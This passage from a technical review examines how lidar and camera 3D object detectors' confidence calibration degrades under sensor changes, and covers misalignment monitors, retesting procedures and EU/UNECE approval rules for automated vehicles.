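Beemelmanns and colleagues describe the uncorrected lidar detector as overconfident on normal data. They don't report whether it is overconfident or underconfident on each altered scan, and neither D-ECE nor LaECE distinguishes between the two. Comparing the two measures still rules out some possibilities.

The LaECE target is the precision reduced by position errors, so it is never higher than the precision. A score above the precision is therefore at least as far above the LaECE target. If all of a detector's scores were above the precision, its LaECE would be at least as large as its D-ECE. On the altered scans, the uncorrected lidar detector had an LaECE of 21.6 and a D-ECE of 22.5, so some of its scores must have been below the precision. The averages don't show how many or under which alteration.

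A score below the LaECE target is at least as far below the precision, so such scores can't contribute more to LaECE than the total D-ECE. Under misalignment, the corrected detector's LaECE exceeds its D-ECE by 9.4 points, so at least 9.4 points of its LaECE come from scores that are too high for the boxes' actual positions. On normal data the total LaECE is only 9.1, so misalignment increased this kind of overconfidence.

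The likely reason is that a car in a shifted scan still looks like a car. The detector recognises it and places the box around its points, but the real car is somewhere else. If the lidar is turned 3 degrees, a car 30 m away appears about 1.6 m from its true position. D-ECE counts the box as correct under a 2 m rule, but LaECE counts it as only about a fifth correct. This helps to explain why LaECE rose more. The average understates the problem in a misaligned vehicle, because an average of only two fifths of the test data were misaligned.

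Removing beams seems to have had a more mixed effect. With fewer beams, LaECE exceeds D-ECE by only 3.1 points. If every score had been too high, this difference would equal the average penalty for position errors. That penalty is at least 6.8 points on normal data, and removing beams is unlikely to improve the placement of boxes. A large fall in precision could also shrink the penalty, but it is more likely that some scores were too low. The same reasoning applies to random point removal. Low scores in both cases would fit the earlier prediction that a sparser lidar lowers scores, but they are inferred from averages rather than measured directly.

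### Adjusting scores for unfamiliar objects

Unlike the standard corrections, the density-aware correction in *Query2Uncertainty* considers how much a detected object resembles those in the training data:

1. After training, software runs the detector on the training data again and saves the final query, a list of 256 numbers, for each box that matched a real object.
2. For each class, it fits a normalising flow, a network that estimates how common any given query is among the saved ones. This estimate is the query's density.
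3. For a new box, it combines the class densities, giving common classes more weight, and takes the logarithm.
4. It compares the result with the average on the data used to fit the correction. The difference, in standard deviations, is the familiarity $\rho$, which is strongly negative for an unusual object.

Temperature scaling then uses a different temperature for each box:

$$T'=T\,\big[1+\gamma\tanh(k\rho)\big]$$

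Here $T$ is the ordinary temperature, $k$ is a fitted constant and $\gamma$ limits the adjustment. Beemelmanns and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.2, so familiarity can change the temperature by at most 20 per cent. With an ordinary temperature of 1.5, a score of 0.8 becomes 0.72. For a very unfamiliar object the temperature can rise to 1.8, which lowers the score to 0.68. This adjustment is too small to compensate for a halving of the detector's precision.

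The Platt version adjusts the scale and the shift in the same way. The isotonic version combines the score $s$ and the familiarity $\rho$ into one number, $u=w_1s+w_2\rho+w_0$, and fits the usual stepped curve to it, with no 20 per cent limit. All three versions are fitted on normal data, so they need no labels from the new sensor.

The table compares isotonic regression with and without familiarity for the lidar detector, again as D-ECE with one correction per class.

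| Test data | Isotonic regression | Density-aware isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Beams removed | 8.6 | 6.8 |
| Misalignment | 11.0 | 9.3 |
| Points removed | 4.4 | 4.3 |
| Motion blur | 4.7 | 4.9 |
| Fog | 6.4 | 7.0 |
| Snow | 7.4 | 9.0 |

Familiarity made the scores more reliable when beams were missing or the scan was misaligned, but less reliable in snow and fog. The average error over all six alterations therefore barely changed, from 7.1 to 6.9. With beams removed, the error is still nearly four times that on normal data. Better calibration may also lower the scores, which would push more correct boxes below a planner's threshold.

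The normalising flow takes about 9 milliseconds for 300 queries on a data-centre graphics processor. A simpler density estimate, a mixture of Gaussians, takes 0.6 milliseconds and calibrates almost as well. In the Platt version, the lidar detector's average D-ECE on altered data was 7.0 with the mixture and 6.8 with the flow.

### Predicted position errors

The lidar detector in *Query2Uncertainty* predicts position variances, and the table gives their miscalibration area, where zero is ideal. Plain scaling and density-aware scaling both use one correction per class.

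| Test data | Uncorrected (%) | Plain scaling (%) | Density-aware scaling (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4.7 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Points removed | 6.0 | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| Beams removed | 6.8 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Misalignment | 8.2 | 7.6 | 8.9 |

Density-aware scaling helped with missing points and beams, but under misalignment it did worse than no correction. An object in a misaligned scan may look familiar, in which case the method would not widen its intervals. That would explain why the intervals did not improve, but not why they became less accurate than the uncorrected ones.

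Beemelmanns and colleagues also predicted the variance from the object's distance alone, with a separate fit for each class. The area was 4.7 per cent on normal data, 12.6 per cent with beams removed and 16.1 per cent under misalignment. A relation between distance and error learned with one lidar evidently doesn't hold for a much sparser or wrongly aligned one. Because of the measure's limits described earlier, these results don't show whether the intervals were too narrow, and they don't cover missed objects or badly misplaced boxes.

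### Lidar segmentation on another sensor

*Calib3D* (Kong, Xu and colleagues, 2024) measured the confidence of lidar segmentation networks, which label points instead of drawing boxes. It used altered scans from the Robo3D benchmark, including a test with missing beams and one called "cross sensor". The table gives the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy of the point labels, for three uncorrected networks. SemanticKITTI is a version of KITTI with a label for every point.

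| Network | nuScenes: normal | Beams missing | Cross sensor | SemanticKITTI: normal | Beams missing | Cross sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MinkUNet | 2.45 | 2.58 | 4.25 | 3.04 | 2.87 | 3.15 |
| FRNet | 2.27 | 2.52 | 5.24 | 3.46 | 2.71 | 5.08 |
| SPVCNN | 2.57 | 2.88 | 4.80 | 3.46 | 3.01 | 3.27 |

On nuScenes, the cross-sensor test raised the error by 70 to 130 per cent. On SemanticKITTI, it raised FRNet's error by about half but hardly changed that of the other two networks. Missing beams raised the error slightly on nuScenes and lowered it on SemanticKITTI. For detection, however, *Query2Uncertainty* found that missing beams raised the error greatly.

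Errors are counted differently in segmentation and detection. Segmentation scores include only points that are still in the scan, so a car that loses all its points no longer affects the score. Many of the remaining points lie on large, easy surfaces such as the road. A segmentation network can therefore be well calibrated on the remaining points even if a detector would miss the car.

These errors are unsigned, so they don't show whether a model was overconfident or underconfident. Kong and colleagues did find overconfidence at long range, where accuracy fell but confidence stayed high, but this was on ordinary scans. Their remedy raises the temperature in proportion to a point's distance. On the nuScenes cross-sensor test, it lowered MinkUNet's error from 4.25 to 3.20, but FRNet's only from 5.24 to 5.11. Ordinary temperature scaling lowered MinkUNet's error to 4.15.

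### Corrections and thresholds moved between KITTI and nuScenes

Researchers have moved corrections from one lidar to another since at least 2019, when Feng and colleagues fitted corrections on KITTI, recorded with a 64-beam lidar, and applied them to nuScenes, recorded with a 32-beam lidar. Their error measure is an average over the class score and six box variables, so the class score has only a seventh of the weight.

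| Correction | Error on KITTI | Error on nuScenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.159 | 0.218 |
| Temperature scaling fitted on KITTI | 0.059 | 0.126 |
| Isotonic regression fitted on KITTI | 0.011 | 0.120 |
| Temperature scaling with 1% of nuScenes | – | 0.078 |
| Isotonic regression with 1% of nuScenes | – | 0.030 |

Feng and colleagues claim good generalisation because the KITTI corrections nearly halved the error on nuScenes. But isotonic regression's error was eleven times as large on nuScenes as on KITTI, and a small sample of nuScenes data removed most of the difference. The result is an early sign that old corrections help only partly on new data. Feng and colleagues don't say whether the detector itself was retrained on nuScenes, and the location and weather changed along with the lidar. The combined figures also don't show whether the errors on nuScenes came from scores that were too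 high or too low.

In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, Patel and Jung (2026) tested whether an uncertainty threshold that keeps wrong boxes rare in one condition still does so in another. They trained separate groups of PointPillars networks on KITTI and nuScenes. One of their two uncertainty measures is one minus the group's average confidence, and the other increases as the networks disagree more about the box. They chose a threshold in one condition, used it unchanged in another, and measured the share of accepted boxes that were wrong.

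If each frame is treated as independent, the share of wrong boxes exceeded the chosen limit after some shifts from near to far objects, from clear weather to rain, and between the two datasets. In those cases, the uncertainty of wrong boxes was too low for the threshold to reject them, which is a form of overconfidence. Where the share stayed within the limit after a shift, the threshold rejected most of the correct boxes, so the vehicle would miss many cars. In rain, the measure of how well uncertainty separates correct from wrong boxes didn't fall even though the threshold failed. Like AP, a ranking measure of this kind can therefore fail to reveal the problem.

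However, consecutive frames show much the same scene, and when Patel and Jung counted whole recordings instead of frames, they had too little data to draw any conclusion. They also used a different detector for each dataset, so their experiment shows that a threshold may not suit another detector and dataset, but it doesn't isolate the effect of moving one detector to a new lidar.

Thresholds also matter in self-training, where boxes scored above a confidence threshold become training labels. Deshmukh and colleagues point out that overconfidence adds wrong labels, while underconfidence discards correct ones. Either problem could have contributed to ST3D's losses on thinned KITTI scans. Deshmukh and colleagues add that confidence can become less reliable even when adaptation makes features from the two domains similar, so better accuracy after adaptation doesn't guarantee more reliable confidence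 scores.

### Cameras without a measurement on a new rig

PETR's D-ECE rose from 8.6 to 13.0 per cent on images altered by snow, fog, motion blur, brightness and darkness. None of these alterations changes the lens, height, direction or number of cameras. *MultiCorrupt* includes dropped camera frames and misalignment between lidar and cameras, but the published PETR results include neither. Beemelmanns and colleagues plot how PETR's class uncertainty, position variance and density change as images become brighter. A similar plot for changing focal length would be far more useful here.

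In another test, which changed the city but not the camera rig, PETR was trained and its corrections fitted on nuScenes recordings from Boston, and it was then tested on recordings from Singapore. D-ECE was 10.1 per cent without correction, 5.1 per cent with class-wise isotonic regression and 3.6 per cent with the density-aware version.

A brief search found no score histograms, false-positive counts at a fixed threshold or predicted depth variances for a detector moved to a new focal length, camera height or rig. Kuang and colleagues provide indirect evidence by reporting position and size errors for BEVDepth. The size error is one minus the overlap between the predicted and true boxes after their centres and headings are aligned. "Trained" means the detector was trained on the target dataset.

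| Transfer | Position error, direct (m) | Position error, trained (m) | Size error, direct | Size error, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes to Lyft | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| nuScenes to Waymo | 1.30 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Lyft to nuScenes | 1.14 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Waymo to nuScenes | 1.31 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.18 |

In the first three transfers, position estimates degrade much more than size estimates, as expected if the detector still recognises cars but puts them in the wrong place. In Wang and colleagues' virtual-depth experiment, rescaling depth recovered much of the lost accuracy on Waymo, so the network must have recognised many of the cars despite having trained on no Waymo images. Both results fit the earlier argument that a new camera leaves misplaced boxes with high scores, but overconfidence is only an inference here because none of these experiments reports the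 scores.

The inference has weak points. The errors exclude the worst-placed boxes. A detector that has learned the average size of a car would also get the size roughly right, even for a box on empty road that happened to be near a car. And the earlier argument is less certain for BEV detectors such as BEVDepth.

Wrong depth alone shouldn't cause the remaining size errors, which were about 0.75 on both Waymo and Lyft for BEVFormer and PETR trained on nuScenes. Swapping length and width would give a car 4.6 m long and 1.9 m wide a size error of 0.74. It would also produce a heading error of 90 degrees, close to both detectors' averages on Waymo. A difference in how the datasets describe boxes may therefore have caused part of these errors, so they are poor evidence about recognition or confidence. That difference can't fully explain BEVDepth's size error of 0.77 when trained on Waymo and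 tested on nuScenes, where its heading error was only about 30 degrees.

The missing measurements may not require new driving data, because researchers who measured AP after direct transfer already had the confidence scores needed to calculate D-ECE. The 28 simulated transfers in *UniDrive* would be especially useful because the routes stayed the same while the cameras changed. D-ECE and recall for those transfers, grouped by distance, would show whether a new lens leaves misplaced boxes with high scores, lowers the scores or makes the detector miss cars.

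## Recognising a changed sensor configuration and retesting for it

Unlike a change in the weather, a new sensor configuration is usually planned. The vehicle's builder knows which lidar it chose and where the cameras sit, and can check whether the detector has passed its tests on that configuration. The vehicle can repeat this check each time it starts, before the detector reports any boxes.

The comparison needs a record of approved configurations. Each entry pairs one version of the detector's weights with the sensors on which it passed testing. The entry lists each sensor's model, firmware, position and angle, as well as the lidar's beam angles and the focal length of the camera images after resizing. If no entry matches, automated driving stays off until engineers have tested the new combination.

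For planned changes, checking the configuration against a list is a better safeguard than confidence scores. The check doesn't use the detector's output, so misplaced boxes with high scores and missed objects can't affect it. But it can't estimate how much accuracy the detector would lose with an unlisted configuration, and it also blocks harmless changes, such as the swap of one rear camera that didn't reduce accuracy in the simulated UniDrive tests. Engineers also have to choose tolerances for a match. Monocular detectors lost accuracy when the supplied focal length was off by only 2 per cent, so an entry that gave only the camera's resolution would be far too coarse.

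### Changes missing from the record

The record describes the vehicle as the builder or a workshop last documented it. The lookup can detect a wrong replacement camera if the camera reports its model electronically, but it can't detect a new windscreen that bends light differently in front of the same camera, or a mount turned two degrees by a collision.

A heavy load can also change a camera's view without altering any part. If it lowers the rear axle of a car with a 2.8 m wheelbase by 5 cm, the car tilts upwards by about one degree. As calculated earlier, this affects the camera's view of an object 30 m away almost as much as raising the camera by half a metre. Other changes happen slowly. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that ageing lasers and light detectors shorten a lidar's range, while wear in the scanning mechanism reduces its field of view and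 resolution.

The table compares four checks that need no labelled data. Its entries follow from how each check works.

| Change | Points per beam | Road plane in the lidar scan | Lidar-camera alignment | Distance from training features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed or weak beams | Notices | Misses | Misses | May notice |
| Lidar tilted on its mount | Misses | Notices | Notices | Uncertain |
| Lidar turned left or right | Misses | Misses | Notices | Uncertain |
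| Camera turned on its mount | Misses | Misses | Notices | Unlikely to notice |
| New lens or windscreen, old parameters stored | Misses | Misses | Notices if the change is large | Unlikely to notice |
| New lens, correct parameters stored | Misses | Misses | Misses | Unlikely to notice |
| Heavy load | Misses | Notices | Misses | Unlikely to notice |

### Points per beam and the road plane

Software checks each lidar beam by comparing the number of returns it gives on later drives with a stored record of its normal count. A dead beam's count drops to zero at once, while a weakening laser loses its distant returns first. The comparison should cover hours of driving, because beams that point above the horizon return little on an open road and rain can temporarily reduce returns across the whole scan.

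*When LiDAR Fades, Radar Takes Over* (2026) describes a more elaborate version. A network learns to reproduce short sequences of measurements from normal lidar scans, so training needs no examples of failure. A rise in its reconstruction error then raises an alarm. The method is meant for dust and other airborne obscurants. Worn hardware may also trigger the alarm, but the alarm wouldn't identify the cause.

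The second check fits a plane to the road points. If the lidar is mounted 1.8 m above the road, the plane should be level and 1.8 m below the sensor. A one-degree forward or backward tilt makes the road 30 m ahead appear 52 cm too high or too low in the scan. Hills cause brief errors of the same kind, so this check also needs averaging. The check misses a lidar that has turned left or right, because a flat road stays in the same plane.

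### Comparing the lidar with the vehicle's motion

*FlowCalib* (Tahiraj, Wittal and Lienkamp, 2026) uses the apparent motion of static objects to check whether a lidar has turned. When a car drives straight ahead, these objects should move straight backwards in the scans. If the lidar has turned by 3 degrees, they also drift sideways by about 52 cm for every 10 m driven. A network learns to recognise such patterns. The researchers tested it on nuScenes scans that they had rotated in software.

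| Rotation added to the scans | Share flagged as misaligned (%) |
|---|---|
| At most 0.4°, which counts as aligned | 26 |
| 0.5° to 1° | 80 |
| 1° to 2° | 80 |
| 2° to 5° | 90 |
| Left or right only | 96 |
| Roll only | 93 |
| Pitch only | 25 |

The monitor flagged scans with pitch errors no more often than aligned scans, so it would miss the loaded car. Tahiraj and colleagues suggest this is because pitch moves all points up or down uniformly, which leaves little pattern to recognise. The road plane shows pitch clearly, so the two checks complement each other.

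The false alarms are a bigger obstacle. In a fleet of 1,000 vehicles with one misaligned lidar, testing each vehicle once would raise about 260 false alarms and catch at most one real fault. Combining many scans would help, but only if the errors don't recur on the same vehicle or route. The test also used the dataset's labels to remove moving objects. On the road, without labels, the software would have to rely on a detector that the changed sensor may have made worse.

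### Comparing the lidar with the cameras

Software can also project lidar points into a camera image and check that they land on the right objects. Tahiraj, Swadiryus and colleagues (2025), in *Cal or No Cal?*, train one network to encode the image and another to encode the projected depths. If $D$ is the distance between the two sets of features at one place in the image, the training loss there is

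$$L=(1-y)\,D^2+y\,\max(0,\,m-D)^2$$

where $y$ is 0 for correct sensor parameters and 1 for falsified ones. Training therefore pulls matching features together and pushes mismatched ones at least a margin $m$ apart. A classifier then decides whether the frame is aligned.

On KITTI, the monitor caught 98 per cent of rotations between 0.5 and 1 degree and 98 per cent of shifts between 4 and 10 cm, with no false alarms. An earlier monitor caught nearly all the same rotations, but its precision implies that it wrongly flagged about 28 per cent of aligned frames. The newer result comes from a single recording of 4,541 frames. Even if those frames were independent, a monitor with a true false-alarm rate of one in 1,500 frames could produce no false alarms in a recording of that length. At ten frames a second, that rate would mean a false alarm every two and a half minutes, so a vehicle would need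 several alarms in a row before acting.

The researchers also falsified the intrinsics, a kind of error absent from the monitor's training data. The monitor detected 88 per cent of errors of 3 to 5 per cent and 93 per cent of errors of 10 to 20 per cent, with about 1 per cent false alarms. These errors were all larger than the 2 per cent error that had already degraded the monocular detectors.

Alignment is a limited test for configuration shift because it shows only whether the stored parameters match the sensors, not whether the detector's weights suit them. If a workshop fits a new lens and enters the correct focal length, the points line up again and the monitor raises no alarm, although the detector may still misplace every car. The monitor is a network trained on data from KITTI's sensors, so it might also need retraining for another vehicle.

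Misalignment between a lidar and a camera does not show which sensor moved. In *FlowCalib*, turning the lidar by 3 degrees or the camera by 3 degrees the other way produced the same relative error, but four detectors that combine both sensors lost much accuracy only when the lidar had turned. Software that always corrects the lidar to match the camera could therefore add an error to the lidar's calibration when only the camera has moved. *Auditing Targetless Camera-LiDAR Extrinsic Correction before Recursive Use* (2026) addresses the related risk of harmful corrections with a module that withholds a correction when its confidence is unreliable, though it also uses synthetic drift.

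The vehicle can test the weights more directly by comparing a camera network's predicted depth with the lidar's measured depth at the same pixel. If a BEVDepth network trained on nuScenes judged depth by apparent size, the ratio of predicted to measured depth on Waymo's resized images would be about 0.73 at every distance. A steady ratio other than 1 would reveal a new lens even if the stored parameters were correct. Noise in the depth estimates would hide small changes, and the comparison wouldn't detect missing lidar beams.

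### Distance from the training data

A monitor can also measure how far the detector's internal features are from those of its training data. The density-aware correction described earlier does this for each box, and it improved the scores when beams were missing. But a car seen through a new lens may produce much the same features as cars in the training data, so this check is weakest where misplaced boxes are most likely to keep high scores.

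Published error rates for such methods mostly concern unfamiliar objects. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports 1.43 per cent false positives at 95 per cent detection, and *ALOOD* (2026) also tests unknown objects. These rates don't carry over to a new lidar, which changes how every object and the road appear in the data. *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (2026) studies a case closer to a sensor change. It removes lidar beams and tracks an internal weight that governs how a detector combines its sensors, but this weight is used to adjust the detector, not to raise an alarm.

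*TRIM* (2026) instead looks for signs of missed objects in a lidar detector's activations over successive frames. On nuScenes, this worked better than judging each frame alone. A test of *TRIM* on thinned scans would show whether it also works with a sparser lidar.

### A retest for the new configuration

Once a change is known, engineers can measure its effect instead of inferring it. The best data come from old and new sensors recording together, as on the shared bracket in the *CMD* dataset, so that one set of labels serves both. A retest could then proceed as follows:

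1. Run the existing detector on both recordings, with the score threshold that the vehicle uses.
2. Compare accuracy by class and distance, and list the objects that the detector finds with only one of the two configurations.
3. Train a second detector on part of the new recordings. The accuracy it regains was lost to mismatch.
4. Refit the confidence correction on new data, then check D-ECE and recall on separate drives.

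Paired recordings make small losses easier to detect. Suppose the detector finds 90 per cent of 2,000 objects with the old sensors and 88 per cent with the new ones. It finds $b=80$ objects only with the old sensors and $c=40$ only with the new. The standard error of the difference is

$$SE=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

With $n=2{,}000$, the standard error is 0.55 percentage points, so the loss of 2 points is clear. With two separate sets of 2,000 objects, the standard error would be 0.99 points and the same loss would be borderline. Both figures assume independent objects, so a parked car seen in many frames should count once.

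The breakdown by distance matters because nearby objects usually make up most of the total. In this invented example, the new lidar covers the area near the vehicle better but has fewer beams near the horizon.

| Distance | Cars | Found with old lidar | Found with new lidar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20 m | 600 | 540 (90%) | 576 (96%) |
| 20–40 m | 300 | 240 (80%) | 240 (80%) |
| 40–60 m | 100 | 60 (60%) | 24 (24%) |
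| All | 1,000 | 840 (84%) | 840 (84%) |

Total recall is unchanged, but the detector now misses three quarters of the cars beyond 40 m. A vehicle at 70 km/h that brakes at 6 m/s² after a half-second delay needs about 41 m to stop. The detector is therefore missing cars at the distances where it has to find a stationary car for the vehicle to stop in time.

### What the rules require

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs EU approval of fully automated vehicles, already requires part of an approved-configuration record, since manufacturers must describe the sensors and their installation. Each approval covers a vehicle type, and vehicles of the same type may not differ in essential aspects such as the design of the driving system or features that significantly influence its performance.

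That definition gives no figure for how far a sensor may move before the vehicle becomes a new type. A fixed distance would be hard to justify, because the effect depends on the detector. One BEV network's score fell by almost half when its camera was raised 20 cm. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended several definitions but left this one unchanged. The original regulation also defines an identification number for the approved software. A lens swap needn't change the software, so the number alone wouldn't reveal the swap.

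The regulation separates hazards caused by malfunctions from hazards caused by functional insufficiencies, such as missed detections. A configuration shift with sensors that work properly belongs with the insufficiencies, which the international standard ISO 21448 also covers. The American standard UL 4600 covers the safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that an automated vehicle is acceptably safe. Under that approach, a new lidar weakens any evidence the developer gathered with the old one.

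For driver assistance, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) defines a vehicle type in similar terms. Its definition of detection range also accounts for how the sensors deteriorate over the vehicle's lifetime.

UN rules for fully automated driving are close to taking effect. The responsible forum adopted them on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), and a United Nations (2026) notice of 30 July gave countries six months to object. According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the draft relies more on safety management, a safety case and in-service monitoring than on fixed pass-or-fail tests. Manufacturers would therefore have much of the responsibility for deciding what to retest.

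A working-group document from May 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, lists "system updates and thresholds" among its topics. A Dutch proposal for October, also summarised there, would govern AI through company processes such as change control and avoid new approval for model updates. The proposal concerns models rather than sensors, but updating a model's weights can create as bad a mismatch as changing the sensors, so change control would have to track weights and sensors together.

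### Waymo's account of its hardware changes

The sixth-generation Driver from Waymo, the robotaxi company, has 13 cameras instead of 29 and four lidars instead of five, according to Highways News' *Waymo begins fully autonomous operations with sixth-generation Driver*. When it presented the system, Waymo (2024) claimed that experience from earlier hardware "drastically reduces" the miles needed to train and validate its models. It said it had combined closed-course tests with thousands of miles on real roads and millions in simulation. Eighteen months later, Waymo (2026) announced the start of fully autonomous operation and said it could reconfigure the sensors and generalise its AI for different vehicles.

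Waymo's *Designed to deliver* (2021) explains that the company's short-range lidars sit higher on heavy trucks than on cars, so Waymo extended their range to cover the area around the cab.

These are company claims. Neither the 2024 nor the 2026 announcement compares detection accuracy or confidence between the two generations, or gives the number of miles saved. Tanaka and colleagues' independent results make the saving plausible, because their taxi detector almost matched one built for the bus, but only after further training on a tenth of the labelled bus data.
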